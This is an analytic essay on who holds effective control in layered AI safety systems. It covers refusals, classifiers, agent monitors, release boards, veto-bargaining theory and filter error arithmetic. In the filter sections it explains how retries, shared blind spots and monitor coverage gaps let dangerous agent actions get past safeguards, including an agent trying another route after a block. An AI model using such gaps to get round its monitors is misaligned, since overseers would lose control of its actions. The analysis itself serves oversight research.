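# Where effective control lies in layered AI safety systems

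## What a layered safety system is and what it means to control it

A layered AI safety system is a set of separate safeguards that a company places around an AI model, so that if one misses a problem, another may still catch it. Some safeguards apply to single conversations: the model is trained to decline certain requests, filters can block a question or an answer, and monitoring programs can halt an AI agent mid-task. Others apply to the model as a product, chiefly the committees that can delay or refuse its release. A veto layer is any component, automated or human, that can block an output, an action or a release but does not produce it. Trained refusals are not veto layers, because the model that declines to answer is the same one that would produce the answer.

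Training remains the first line of defence against misuse but does not yet prevent all of it, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on misuse detectors for Google's models. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, therefore now routinely add separate classifiers, which are automated systems that label a request, an output or an action as allowed or blocked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about its model GPT-6 Astra, lists the same two layers and adds a third, which detects and disrupts threats after the conversation is over.

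It is hard to tell from a diagram of a layered safety system who makes the decisions. A classifier can block a reply, but someone chose what it looks for and how suspicious a reply must be to get blocked. An advisory group can recommend a delay, but executives can reject the recommendation. An organisation chart shows formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide. Whoever has the information usually has real authority, which is actual influence over the decision.

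### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for help with a failed laboratory experiment on a respiratory virus. Specialists call such a request dual use because a vaccine researcher might send it, but so might someone planning an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes the layers of safeguards that would handle the request. Some of these layers run in parallel, so their order is less strict in practice than a written description suggests.

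The first layer is the model's trained refusals. OpenAI uses examples of harmful and harmless requests to train the model to refuse the harmful ones and help with the others. It can also switch on a stricter version of this boundary for accounts it rates as higher risk. With no other safeguards in place, OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier models.

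Classifiers form a layer around the model. A fast one checks whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the "safety reasoner", classifies the reply against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to produce its next words. These classifiers can pause the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

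The virus question might well be blocked here, since OpenAI restricts this kind of troubleshooting for ordinary users. A life-sciences organisation that has passed OpenAI's vetting works under looser settings and might get an answer. Other products use a fallback, sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*.

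When a user runs an agent, a model that executes commands and edits files on its own, a further check can apply to each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before every command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that each action now goes through a classifier, which is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The classifier now holds a veto that the user used to hold, at least nominally.

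A monitor checks a longer stretch of behaviour. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), its actions and the rest of the conversation for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. It can automatically pause or end the conversation. But OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes, because the agent keeps working while the monitor checks.

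The last layer acts on accounts. When an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer, and may then restrict, suspend or ban it. These measures cannot take back an answer the user has already read. OpenAI still relies on them in biology because it hypothesizes that attackers would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, one answer slipping through matters less than it seems, and a later ban still hinders attackers considerably. The company also calls account enforcement a coarse tool, because it will sometimes catch people doing valuable defensive work.

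### One model, from evaluation to release

A whole model's path to deployment is slower and involves more people. At OpenAI it begins with evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets frontier AI laws, says that staff test each covered model before deployment against performance levels they have fixed in advance. Reaching such a level indicates that the model may have entered a higher tier of risk, but the final determination rests on what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment of all the evidence. If the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model until it has added more protection.

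An internal committee then weighs the case. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under these rules, the advisory group is not a full release board, which can approve, delay or refuse a model's deployment, because its only formal power is to advise.

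The rulebook dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. Astra's release still followed the old sequence, in which the advisory group made a recommendation and leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions an earlier alignment evaluation that could block the model even from use inside the company. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. The company can therefore halt its own work, though it also decided when to resume.

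Outside testers contribute evidence. For Astra, they included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the security laboratory Irregular, and four private firms that OpenAI engaged to attack the safeguards. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, a result that depends partly on the criteria. Governments are involved through law. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it commits to reporting certain safety incidents to the authorities within set deadlines. OpenAI's own staff initially assess whether an incident must be reported.

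### Error rates, threshold and coverage

A veto layer's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. In SecureBio's test of Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, so its false negative rate was 17.1% and its false positive rate was 4.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher false negative rate, 33.8%, and a lower false positive rate, 1%. These rates are for all the safeguards together on one set of test questions, not for everyday traffic, and they count as refusals some answers that a jury of models judged to have no real substance.

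The threshold is the level of suspicion at which a classifier or monitor blocks. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, gives an example. A checking program compares a chatbot's answer to a clinical question with a set of medical guidelines and finds support for three of its four claims, scoring it 0.75. The hospital's threshold is 0.85, so the answer goes to a human for review. If the hospital had chosen 0.70, the same answer would have gone out without review, with no change to the chatbot or the checking program. Anthropic made a similar choice when it deliberately tuned the classifiers on Fable 5 to be cautious, accepting that they would sometimes block benign requests.

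Coverage is the share of relevant actions or decisions that reach the veto layer. If an agent takes a hundred risky actions and eighty of them pass through a monitor, coverage is 80%, and the monitor's error rates don't apply to the other twenty. Astra's monitor has such gaps. OpenAI does not apply it in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces through which other companies' software calls the model, because, it says, the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. In a second interface, the Responses API, the monitor reads some requests and can raise an alert about them, but it cannot connect them into a single history or pause the conversation automatically.

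### What control means

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the institutions around frontier AI, gives the fullest recent definition of control. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people and institutions must also be accountable if they fail to use that capacity when they should. Under this definition, warning, auditing and publishing reports do not amount to control. If a decision cannot be reversed, control exists only if someone can act before the point of no return.

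Rosenbacke and colleagues also separate technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control is whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. In OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra, for example, software pages staff who can halt a workload. Technical control requires that the page arrives and the halt works. Institutional control depends on whether the person on duty understands the page, may act without asking a superior, and is free to stop an expensive training run. Better software can't supply those conditions, but institutional control still depends on technical control, because even someone with full formal authority can't stop what they can't see.

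The definition is a proposal and carries no empirical proof; three of its authors, as they disclose, work on tools for this kind of decision review. It also packs two things together. An executive may be perfectly able to stop a release and never have to answer for letting it through. It is useful to keep these apart, and to reserve the term effective control for the practical ability to detect a problem and change or stop the outcome in time, whatever the organisation chart says. Accountability then becomes a separate matter to look into. That gives five questions to put to any layer:

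1. Who sets its scope?
2. Who sees the evidence?
3. Who can stop the outcome in time?
4. Who can override the stop?
5. Who answers for the result?

Even within a single layer, each of these questions can have a different answer. OpenAI sets the scope of Astra's misalignment monitor, including which interfaces it covers. The monitoring software reads the evidence, and business customers can arrange to receive alerts. Users sometimes get an explanation, though OpenAI's privacy commitments can limit its detail. The software can stop a task if it catches the problem early enough. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user whose agent triggered the alarm may review the flagged action and let the work continue, whereas a task running through the API stops. OpenAI's leadership judged these arrangements good enough for a public launch, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask which person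 in the leadership was responsible for that judgement.

### Four candidate answers

People tend to give one of four answers when asked where control lies in such a system. These answers conflict only when they are about the same decision, because whoever controls a single reply does not necessarily control the model's release.

The simplest answer is that the layer with a veto controls the system. Nothing it blocks takes effect, however capable the model behind it, just as a "no-go" from any one station holds a rocket launch. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier has to approve each action the agent proposes.

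Others would say control lies with the model and its builders. A veto can only remove some of what the model produces, and the model's training largely determines how often there is anything to remove. OpenAI describes alignment, the fit between a model's conduct and what people intend, as "the primary lever" against misbehaviour, and hopes that future models will never trigger the monitors.

The people who set thresholds and scope also have control. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the choice of a threshold an accountability decision, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules do not abolish discretion but "relocate it into defining, measuring, and verifying the trigger". In one test, Astra had to write code proving that a software flaw is exploitable. It completed 2.4% of the tasks under its standard settings and 92% under the settings that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

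The remaining answer is that control lies with an authority outside the company. A firm that owns its layers can retune them, dismiss the people who run them and overrule its own committees, so on this view only someone the firm cannot dismiss has real control. Rosenbacke and colleagues model this authority on a bank supervisor who works inside the bank, is not paid by it and can give it orders. As far as they could see in October 2026, no AI laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything, and governments could regulate only within their own borders.

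## What theories of veto power predict

The four candidate answers disagree about how much influence a veto gives its holder. Economists and political scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for school budgets, presidents and legislatures. They use simple games in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it. If the builder of an AI model makes the offers and a release board can refuse them, these games show that a board that never refuses anything may have a good deal of influence or none, so its influence can't be measured by counting refusals.

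### A board and a builder on a line

The standard game comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) and is modeled on places where voters must approve the local school budget. An official proposes a sum, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback fixed in law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The voters can't hold out for the sum they like best, because only the official can put one on the ballot.

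A release decision can take the same form. Possible releases can be placed on a line from 0 to 1, where 0 means the company releases nothing and 1 means it releases everything the builder wants, to all customers and with light safeguards. The board's ideal is 0.3, perhaps a release to a few vetted customers behind strict filters. Each side cares only about how far the outcome is from its own ideal, and the builder knows the board's ideal.

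If the board refuses, the outcome is 0, which is 0.3 away from the board's ideal. It will therefore accept anything up to 0.6, which is 0.3 away on the other side. The builder wants to get as close to 1 as it can, so it proposes 0.6. The board accepts because the game assumes that ties go to the proposer, and it never uses its veto.

The veto still mattered, because without it the builder would have released at 1. But the board is no better off at 0.6 than with no release, so the builder has taken all the gains from the deal. If the board makes the proposal instead and the builder can only accept or refuse, the board proposes 0.3, and the builder accepts because it prefers 0.3 to no release. The release is half the size, even though neither side's preferences have changed. Whoever has the power to propose therefore keeps much of the control.

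*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) uses the same line and gives the general rule that the proposer offers twice the other side's ideal, or 1 if that ideal is 0.5 or higher.

| Board's ideal | Builder's proposal | Vetoes | How far the veto moves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | none | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | none | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | none | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |
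| 0.8 | 1 | none | 0 |

A board whose ideal is 0.5 or more changes nothing, even if it is careful. At 0.5 it wants a much more cautious release than the builder does, but it would accept the full release rather than have none, and the builder knows this. A little capture would therefore be enough to make the veto ineffective. If an overseer's ideal drifts from 0.3 to 0.5, it loses its influence, but its record looks the same as before.

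Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, conclude that nobody can infer the extent of veto power from the frequency of vetoes. So if a company's board has never refused a release, critics would need other evidence to prove that it is a rubber stamp, as would the company to show that the board has restrained it.

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the worse the fallback is for the side that must approve, the more the proposer can get. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. Suppose a board believes that a rival is about to release something less safe, so waiting seems as bad to it as a point at −0.2. That point is 0.5 from the board's ideal of 0.3, so the board will now accept anything up to 0.8. In the original game the law fixes the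 fallback, but inside a company the builder may also be the one who tells the board what will happen if it waits.

### Why real vetoes happen

Real boards and presidents do refuse proposals, and the usual explanation is that the proposer misjudged them. Suppose the builder isn't sure whether the board is strict, with an ideal of 0.3, or lenient, with an ideal above 0.5. It can propose 0.6, which either board would accept but which is 0.4 short of what the builder wants. Or it can propose 1, which gets it everything it wants if the board is lenient and nothing if the board is strict. Under Cameron and McCarty's formula for this case, the gamble is worthwhile when the chance of a strict board is below 40%. At 30%, the builder proposes 1 and the board refuses three times in ten, while at 50% the builder proposes 0.6 and the board never refuses. So a board with a reputation for strictness may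 veto less often than one the builder expects to be lenient.

A lenient board therefore gains by seeming strict. It may threaten to refuse a proposal it finds acceptable, or actually refuse it, in the hope of a better one. Cameron, in *Veto Bargaining*, uses this kind of game theory and American data to show how presidents facing a hostile Congress win concessions through threats and vetoes. In a later essay, *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but as many as 20% of the very important ones when different parties held the presidency and Congress. An AI company's overall refusal rate could be similarly misleading if it combined minor updates with new frontier models.

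Repeated offers make the outcome harder to predict. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a patient proposer who doesn't know the vetoer's ideal and can make repeated offers. In some equilibria, the proposer softens each offer after a refusal, and the vetoer's private information removes most of the proposer's power. In others, the proposer opens with a modest offer that only a strict vetoer would accept. A refusal then reveals that the vetoer is lenient, so the proposer can ask for far more. Which of these happens depends on what the two sides expect of each other. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), the proposer can offer a menu instead of a single plan, and the vetoer then often gets exactly what it wants. A board might therefore gain by insisting on seeing several release plans.

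So far we have assumed that the board knows how large a release it wants. A real safety board often doesn't, because that depends on how dangerous the AI model is. Kim and colleagues let the proposer, here the builder, design the test that informs the board. Suppose the board's ideal is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.2, where a negative ideal means that even a very small release would be worse than none. Its average ideal is 0.1, so without a test it accepts at most 0.2. If the builder runs a test that reveals the true ideal, it gets 0.8 half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.4. The test doubles the average size of the release, though it also protects the board in the bad case. But if the board would want some release whatever the test found, Kim and colleagues show that the builder can do no better than to reveal nothing. A builder that chooses which tests to run therefore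 has more power than one that can only make proposals.

### Adding more vetoes

An obvious remedy for a weak board is to add a second one. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Having more veto players, with views further apart, tends to shrink the set of changes that they all prefer to the status quo. The European Union is an example of the reverse. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes how its governments stopped deciding by unanimity under the Single European Act. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years.

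On the release line, a second board with an ideal of 0.2 lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.4. A second board with an ideal of 0.45 has no effect, because it would accept everything the first board accepts. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". On a single line only the strictest veto counts, so a company could add five more lenient committees and change nothing. Real releases involve more than one line, so a board that is lenient about biology but strict about hacking could still add a constraint. Absorption concerns preferences rather than mistakes, so a second classifier with the same aim as the first may still catch what the first one misses.

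An override weakens a veto. Congress can pass a law over the president's veto with two-thirds of each chamber, so it needs to satisfy only the president or the legislators who complete that majority. If a company's leadership can overrule its board and has an ideal of 0.4, the builder can propose 0.8. If the leadership's ideal is 0.5 or higher, the board's veto no longer matters. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, so by Tsebelis's definition the leadership is a veto player and the group is not. The group may still have a lot of influence through means other than a veto.

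### Who has the information

Effective control can come from knowledge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to decide but knows less than a subordinate. They face several projects that look alike at first, some of which are bad, and each tries to tell them apart. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves whatever he recommends, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither succeeds, nothing goes ahead.

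Suppose a board has all the formal authority and works out the answer for itself 20% of the time, while its team does so 90% of the time. The board decides 20% of cases on its own judgment. In the other 80% it depends on the team, so the team has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of decisions. The remaining 8% stay undecided.

That isn't necessarily bad for the board. If the two sides favour the same option half of the time, the board gets its favourite in half of the 72% of cases the team decides, as well as in the 20% it decides itself, for a total of 56%. Formal authority matters only when both sides know the answer and disagree. Both know the answer in 18% of cases and disagree in half of those, so if the company moved the right to decide from the board to the team, and both kept working as hard as before, only 9% of outcomes would change. Doubling the share of cases in which the board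 knows the answer, from 20% to 40%, would have a larger effect, reducing the team's share of decisions from 72% to 54%.

Aghion and Tirole, however, expect a team whose proposals survive less often to have less reason to investigate, and it may also withhold information. In their theory, a subordinate gains from helping the superior investigate only if the superior's preferred option would benefit him enough. A team that finds the answer 90% of the time would gain from helping the board only if the board's preferred option gave it more than 90% of the benefit it would get from its own. Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. With little time before a deadline, the superior makes a cursory check and approves.

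All of this assumes that the team's favourite project is at least tolerable to the board. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote that may be the most useful part of the paper for safety. Suppose one of the plausible projects would do real harm. If the board can check the team's evidence, then even a board that knows nothing can refuse any proposal unless the team shows that it isn't the harmful one. The team still chooses among the acceptable projects, but the board can rule out the harmful one without having to identify it itself.

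### How well this fits AI systems

The bargaining theories have a fair record in politics. Cameron and McCarty list 18 predictions and report substantial support from the few studies that have tested such theories properly. But in an early test, McCarty and Poole rejected several predictions of the simple game, perhaps because presidents also influence the agenda or because Congress doesn't know exactly what they will accept. Cameron finds that the distance between the president's views and those of Congress explains the number of vetoes in each Congress very poorly. In laboratory experiments where people split a sum of money, they also reject low offers that the theory predicts they will accept. A real board might well refuse 0.6 out of irritation, so it is safer to treat 0.6 as the most the builder can hope for.

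A classifier fits the bargaining game badly. It has no ideal point, makes no threats and can't refuse one offer to get a better one later. In place of preferences it has a threshold that someone at the company chose, as if the proposer in the game could decide what the veto player wants. That is a reason to look for control with the people who set the threshold. The theory's prediction that proposers adapt to a rule they know does carry over. Users may stop asking for what the classifier always blocks, and a company may train its AI model to stay within what the classifier permits. Either would lower the number of blocks while the classifier continued to shape what people ask and what the model produces.

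A release board fits better, but it can answer "not yet" as well as yes or no. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can request delays. A delay can give the board time to learn, which moves it from the 80% of cases in which it depends on the team towards the 20% in which it doesn't. A delay also hurts the builder even if the release goes ahead unchanged, so threatening one may win concessions. But a board that can only ask the team for more information depends on what the team chooses to send.

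The biggest difference is the status quo. A refusal or failure to decide keeps an unreleased AI model from running, whereas inaction after release lets it keep running. Suppose it runs at 0.8 and the board still wants 0.3. The board can veto an expansion to 1, but it can't use a veto to get back to 0.3, because the builder has no need to propose anything. The board would need the power to make its own proposal or order a stop. Tsebelis points out that stability is good or bad depending on the status quo. Extra vetoes therefore protect the public before a release, but may make the product harder to restrict afterward.

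Stopping something also costs more than never starting it. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can overrule a subordinate only after a project has begun and must pay for the reversal. If stopping a running model would cost the company 5 units and the board sees 3 units of harm, the board lets it run, although it would have refused the same model before launch. Products differ in the same way. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action waits for the classifier's approval, while OpenAI's agents keep working as the monitor checks them. In the numerical example, the 8% of undecided cases would stop in the first system and go ahead in the second.

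### What records could show

A board with an ideal of 0.3 and a board with an ideal of 0.8 both leave a record with no refusals. Researchers could try to tell them apart by comparing early release plans with the final releases. If the first board has influence, plans written before the builder knew its views should shrink before release. But a builder that anticipates the board perfectly will write 0.6 into the first draft, and the comparison will show no change. Cameron describes the same problem in American politics, where every president has had the veto, so there are no presidents without it for comparison. AI companies write their own rules and can change them, so researchers could compare releases before and after a committee gains or loses a power, although a lot else would probably change at the same time.

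If refusals happen because the builder misjudges what the board will accept, they should cluster around new board members and new kinds of risk, then become rarer as the builder learns. A refusal can also change the next proposal. Cameron compared successive versions of vetoed bills and found that Congress commonly moved them towards the president's position. Someone with access to a company's files could check whether a refused or delayed release came back with stronger safeguards or with the same plan presented better.

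Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to lose. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. In an AI company, useful records would include how long before the planned launch the board received the evidence, whether it asked for tests that the team hadn't offered, and whether any of those tests changed the decision. Classifiers would need a different check. If users and builders adapt, the number of blocks should jump when a company tightens a threshold and then fall back, even though the classifier is no more lenient.

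## How much a filter can decide: error rates, retries and stacked layers

A classifier makes errors, and its error rates show how much difference it can make. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. Every action goes through a classifier, or filter, that catches 80% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the safe ones.

Suppose a filter checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 80% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the safe ones, it stops 80 dangerous actions, misses 20, and blocks about 500 safe ones. Only about one in seven of its blocks stops a dangerous action, because safe actions are so much more common. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the same error rates would bring that share below 2%.

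The 20 misses are harder to find than the 500 false alarms because they are among the roughly 99,420 actions that went ahead. An auditor who checked 5,000 of these at random would expect to find one dangerous action, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. A company may therefore know its false positive rate much better than its false negative rate. Incomplete coverage adds to the misses. If a fifth of all actions never reached the filter, and dangerous actions were equally common among them, the filter would stop 64 dangerous actions instead of 80.

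### Moving the threshold

The table shows the same filter at four thresholds. It assumes that the suspicion scores of safe and dangerous actions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the second row matches the example.

| Threshold | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions blocked | Share of blocks that stop a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 37 | 100 | 39% |
| Original | 20 | 500 | 14% |
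| Strict | 9 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Very strict | 1 | 13,700 | 0.7% |

Moving from the lenient to the original threshold stops 17 more dangerous actions and blocks 400 more safe ones, or about 24 for each dangerous action stopped. Moving from strict to very strict stops only eight more dangerous actions and blocks nearly 1,500 more safe ones for each. Someone has to choose the threshold by deciding how many safe actions are worth blocking to stop one dangerous one, because nothing in the filter determines that number.

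A company that leaves the threshold at its original setting is also making a choice. A slightly stricter threshold would block about 50 more safe actions for each extra dangerous one it stopped, so the company is acting as if a dangerous action were no worse than about 50 needless interruptions. That may be reasonable if the dangerous action is overwriting a draft, but hardly if it is deleting a customer's database.

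The two kinds of error also affect different people. Users lose time when the filter blocks safe work, while the people harmed by a missed action may never have used the product. When Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, it shifted some of the burden of errors towards its users. A better filter could reduce both kinds of error, but with a given filter, whoever sets the threshold decides who bears more of that burden.

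### Influence on the whole output

Another way to measure a filter's influence is to compare the outputs it accepts with everything the model proposed. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) do the mathematics for text that must satisfy a strict rule in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. If the model produces output y with probability a(y), and the filter accepts a share Z of all outputs, then after filtering an accepted output has probability a(y)/Z and a rejected one has probability 0. The accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities, and the paper shows that no other way of always obeying the rule changes the model's distribution less.

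The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Here every accepted output has become more likely by the same factor, 1/Z, so the divergence is −log₂ Z bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the same formula for a system that keeps drawing outputs until it gets a good one.

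A filter that accepts half of all outputs shifts the distribution by 1 bit, and one that accepts 1% shifts it by 6.6 bits. The filter in the example accepts 99.42%, so it shifts the distribution by about 0.008 bits. A shift that small is hard to notice, because an observer who saw only the actions that went ahead would need to see about 120 of them before the odds that a filter was at work doubled.

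The figure is so small because it depends only on how many actions the filter blocks, not on which ones. A machine that blocked 580 actions at random would also score 0.008 bits, but it would usually stop at most one dangerous action. The same formula gives 2.3 bits for the dangerous actions alone, of which the filter accepts 20%, and 0.007 bits for the safe actions alone.

Effective control should be measured by the filter's effect on dangerous cases, not by its average effect over the whole output. The filter has a good deal of control over whether dangerous actions happen, but almost none over the other 99% of what the agents do, which still comes from the model and the people who trained it.

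### When a blocked action can try again

So far we have assumed that a blocked action stays blocked. But an agent may try another route to the same goal after a refusal, and a user may rephrase the request. If the filter blocks each try independently with probability b, it blocks all k tries with probability bᵏ, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − bᵏ.

With b = 0.8, a single dangerous try succeeds 20% of the time. Three tries raise the chance to 49%, and ten raise it to 89%. If everyone behind the 100 dangerous actions tried ten times, the filter would stop about 11 of the actions instead of 80. To keep the chance of success over ten tries at 20%, the filter would have to block about 98% of single tries.

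Real tries are rarely independent. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same input will block an identical request every time. Some dangerous actions may be much easier to recognise than others. If the filter always blocked half of them and blocked the other half 60% of the time, it would still catch 80% on the first try, but only about 50% would get through in ten tries, rather than the 89% the formula predicts. An agent that learns something from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts. The number of tries matters so much that whoever limits it has a share of the control. Account reviews and bans, such as OpenAI's, work partly by keeping k small.

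Retries defeat the filter when the model persists towards the same dangerous goal. Suppose instead that the system makes the model start afresh after each block, and the new action is dangerous only 1 time in 1,000. Replacing all 580 blocked actions this way adds far less than one expected dangerous action to the 20 that already got through.

Persistence also makes the selection measure misleading. If a user wants only dangerous outputs and can retry without limit, a filter that rejects 80% of what the model writes for that user shifts the final output by 2.3 bits, which is a lot by this measure. But the user always ends up with a dangerous output, from the fifth that the filter fails to recognise. The filter changes only which dangerous output the user gets and how soon.

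### Training the model on the filter's verdicts

A company can also use the filter's verdicts to train the model. The simplest way is to delete the outputs the filter rejects and train the model further on the rest. Kim, Thonet and colleagues illustrate this with a rule against using the word "bad". The retrained model uses the word less often but can still produce it, because standard training never reduces the probability of any output to exactly zero. They also prove that, unless P = NP, some combinations of a model and an easily checked rule give filtered output that no efficient word-by-word model can reproduce exactly. They therefore use training to make rejections rarer and keep the filter to enforce the rule.

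Training a model on a filter's verdicts changes what the filter's record means. In the ideal case, the model learns to produce exactly what the filter used to accept. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same action, it then blocks nothing, and the amount by which it shifts the output drops from 0.008 bits to zero. The filter still has an effect through training, because the model now avoids about 80% of the dangerous actions on its own. But about 20 dangerous actions per 100,000 remain, and the filter misses all of them, so a test on this model's own traffic would find a false negative rate of 100% even though the filter is unchanged.

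Another round of training with the same filter wouldn't remove those 20, because the filter would again fail to label them as dangerous. If its misses were random instead, with a fresh 80% chance of catching each dangerous action, every ideal round would cut the number by a factor of five, from 20 to 4 and then to less than 1. In both cases the filter's designers gain influence over the model but lose an independent check, because training a model to satisfy a filter teaches it nothing about dangers the filter can't detect.

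### Multiplying layers

The usual answer to imperfect filters is to use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that many protections are better than one because no known technique is dependable enough alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers fail independently, the chance that a danger gets past them all is the product of their miss rates.

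In the example, a second filter that also misses 20% would cut the number of missed dangerous actions from 20 to 4, and a third would cut it to 0.8. But false alarms add up, because any one layer can block an action. Two filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of safe actions would together block nearly 1,000 of them, and three would block nearly 1,500.

Multiplying the filters' individual miss rates underestimates how many dangerous actions get through when the filters share blind spots. Suppose no filter in the stack can recognise ten of the 100 dangerous actions, and each filter also misses one in nine of the other 90. Each filter alone still misses 20. Two together miss the ten plus about one of the others, so 11 dangerous actions go ahead instead of 4. A third filter reduces the total to slightly more than ten, and adding more filters of this kind can never bring it below ten. In general,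 the combined miss rate of two filters is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the cases the first missed. That second rate is 20% if the filters are independent, but here it is 56%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real layers miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them labelled as actions a system should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

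Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers, which is how many independent layers with the same typical miss rate would do as well. The two blind-spot filters above, which together miss 11%, are worth 1.4 layers, because their typical miss rate of 0.2 raised to the power of 1.4 is about 0.11. By Yang's stricter count, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and using judges from different companies helped little. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1 layers.

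A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the miss rate of the rules alone fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing new in a stack with three judges, which already caught the same actions. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions still caught a few that three judges had let through. A company that publishes each layer's accuracy separately therefore reveals little about how safe the whole stack is.

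The favourable result for rules has limits. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions from areas they didn't target. If two layers' misses are independent, a layer that misses half of the dangers can at best halve what the other lets through. Yang found no sign that the rules and judges shared misses but couldn't establish that their misses were independent. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the layers, and an attacker would look for the cases that all of them miss.

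One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human for review instead of blocking or passing them. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those actions count as caught and 9.8% if they count as not stopped. The right figure depends on whether anyone reviews them and what that person does. A human reviewer may also miss some of the same actions as the classifier.

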